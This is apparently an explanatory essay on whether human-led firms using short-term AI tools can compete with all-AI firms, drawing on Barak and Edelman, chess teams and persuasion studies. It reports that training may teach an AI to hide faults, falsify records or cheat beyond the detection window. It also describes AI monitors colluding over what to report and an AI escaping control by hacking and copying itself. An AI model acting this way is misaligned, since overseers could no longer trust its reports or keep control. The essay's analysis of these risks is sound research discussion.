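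The AI can also benefit when the result of one contest affects later ones. A firm that wins early can spend its profits on better equipment, which makes it more likely to win again, and a firm that keeps losing may go bankrupt. Suppose the loser of each contest pays the winner $1 million, and the firms continue until one runs out of money. The all-AI firm starts with $10 million and its rival with $100 million. At even odds, the all-AI firm would end up with all the money only 9% of the time. With a 52% chance of winning each contest, it would do so 55% of the time.

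In this example, large bets would make a slight advantage in prediction matter less, though one critic suggested they could make it decisive. If the all-AI firm staked its entire $10 million on the first contest, it would have a 48% chance of going bankrupt immediately. A planner with a small advantage does better to make many small bets, which a drug company can't easily do.

### Can people tell short-term AI what to do?

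The human-led firm can keep up only if its AI tools do what people want, and Kosoy objected that even short-term tasks can be hard to specify. Barak replied that hacking, at least, is fairly well specified, because experts catalogue and score security weaknesses, and anyone can check whether an attack works. Kosoy accepted that hacking was a poor example for her case, but pointed out that proving a program secure doesn't help if the attacker exploits a hardware fault. It is even less clear how anyone would verify that precautions against a biological attack were foolproof.

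The drug company would have both kinds of task. Its directors could ask an AI to find compounds that bind to a particular protein, and a laboratory could check the answer. They would find it much harder to say what counts as good advice about which disease to work on.

Another critic described how companies could create long-term AI by accident while trying to correct short-term AI. A company can judge the code an AI writes by reading it or by running it and checking the results. Running it usually reveals more, especially once the AI programs better than the staff do. But if training rewards whatever appears to work, the AI may learn to hide faults or falsify records.

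If the company discovers this a month later and uses those cases to train the AI not to cheat, the AI might learn to be honest. It might instead learn to cheat only in ways the company won't discover within a month, and it would then be choosing actions for their consequences a month away. If the company tries again with a longer delay, it may lengthen the AI's planning horizon further. Barak and Edelman's argument about an AI rewarded for each task separately doesn't cover this case, because the reward now depends on what the company finds out later.

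Companies can use AI systems to monitor other AIs for cheating. Barak argues that this works because AI monitors don't collude, so running several copies with different prompts makes detection more reliable. If each copy independently missed a fifth of cheating, only about one case in ten million would get past ten copies. Barak says he would change his mind if models showed long-term goals of their own that persisted across different jobs. A hundred monitors might then collude with the AI they were watching over what to report, and extra copies would add no protection.

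An AI might also escape human control without being better than people at long-range planning. One reply to the essay suggested that a very capable AI with no advantage in long-term plans would avoid them and do something quick that it was good at, such as breaking into computers and copying itself onto them. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, but they hope that AI tools will also make important computer systems much more secure. Their argument about strategy is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will make superior ten-year plans than to be confident that people will stay in control.

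### Persuading people

A leader also has to win people over, and Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with this. They point out how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. A commenter replied that a person is still much better than another dog at getting the bone, for example by offering something the dog wants more.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that computers play chess far better than people, but argue that there are few other tasks where human limits give AI much room to outdo trained people who use tools. They predict that AI will not do much better than such people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

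AI forecasters have only recently begun to compete with the best human ones, so the first prediction could still be right. The second looks weaker. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating money isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so this doesn't directly refute the prediction. But it suggests that persuasion can be much more effective than even professionals had made it, despite centuries of human practice.

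Asking for a donation is a short-term task, because the canvasser soon knows whether it worked. The human-led firm could use the same AI to win over its own customers, but a rival's AI could try to persuade the person in charge. The all-AI firm might be no safer, since Anthropic's employees easily talked Claude into discounts at the office shop.

AI can be persuasive, but it is not yet a good executive. In the simulated vending business, the best agents earned far less than a good strategy could have. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence, has a section headed "AI still struggles to run a business". These systems are improving quickly, so their current results are a poor guide to what an AI chief executive could do in ten years.

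### What happened to chess teams

Chess offers a precedent for human-led firms with AI advisers. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would no longer add anything.

Their argument depends on this not happening in business. An executive with an AI adviser improves on the AI's decisions only if she is usually right when she overrules it. Suppose she overrules it on a fifth of decisions, and exactly one of them is right each time. If she is right in 60% of those cases, the firm makes the right choice four percentage points more often than if it always followed the AI. If she is right in only 40%, it makes the right choice four points less often.

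People can also improve by learning from engines. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that were missing from human games and used them to create puzzles for four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters did better on new puzzles based on the same ideas. This is some evidence that people can learn from a stronger planner. But the researchers kept only ideas they could teach to another program, and a grandmaster who has learned a few of them will still lose to the engine.

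Chess players could tell when people had stopped improving the play of human-computer teams, because they could play many games and count the results. But the drug company's chief executive might overrule her AI adviser only three or four times in her career about which disease to work on, which is too few for the company to tell which of them was usually right.
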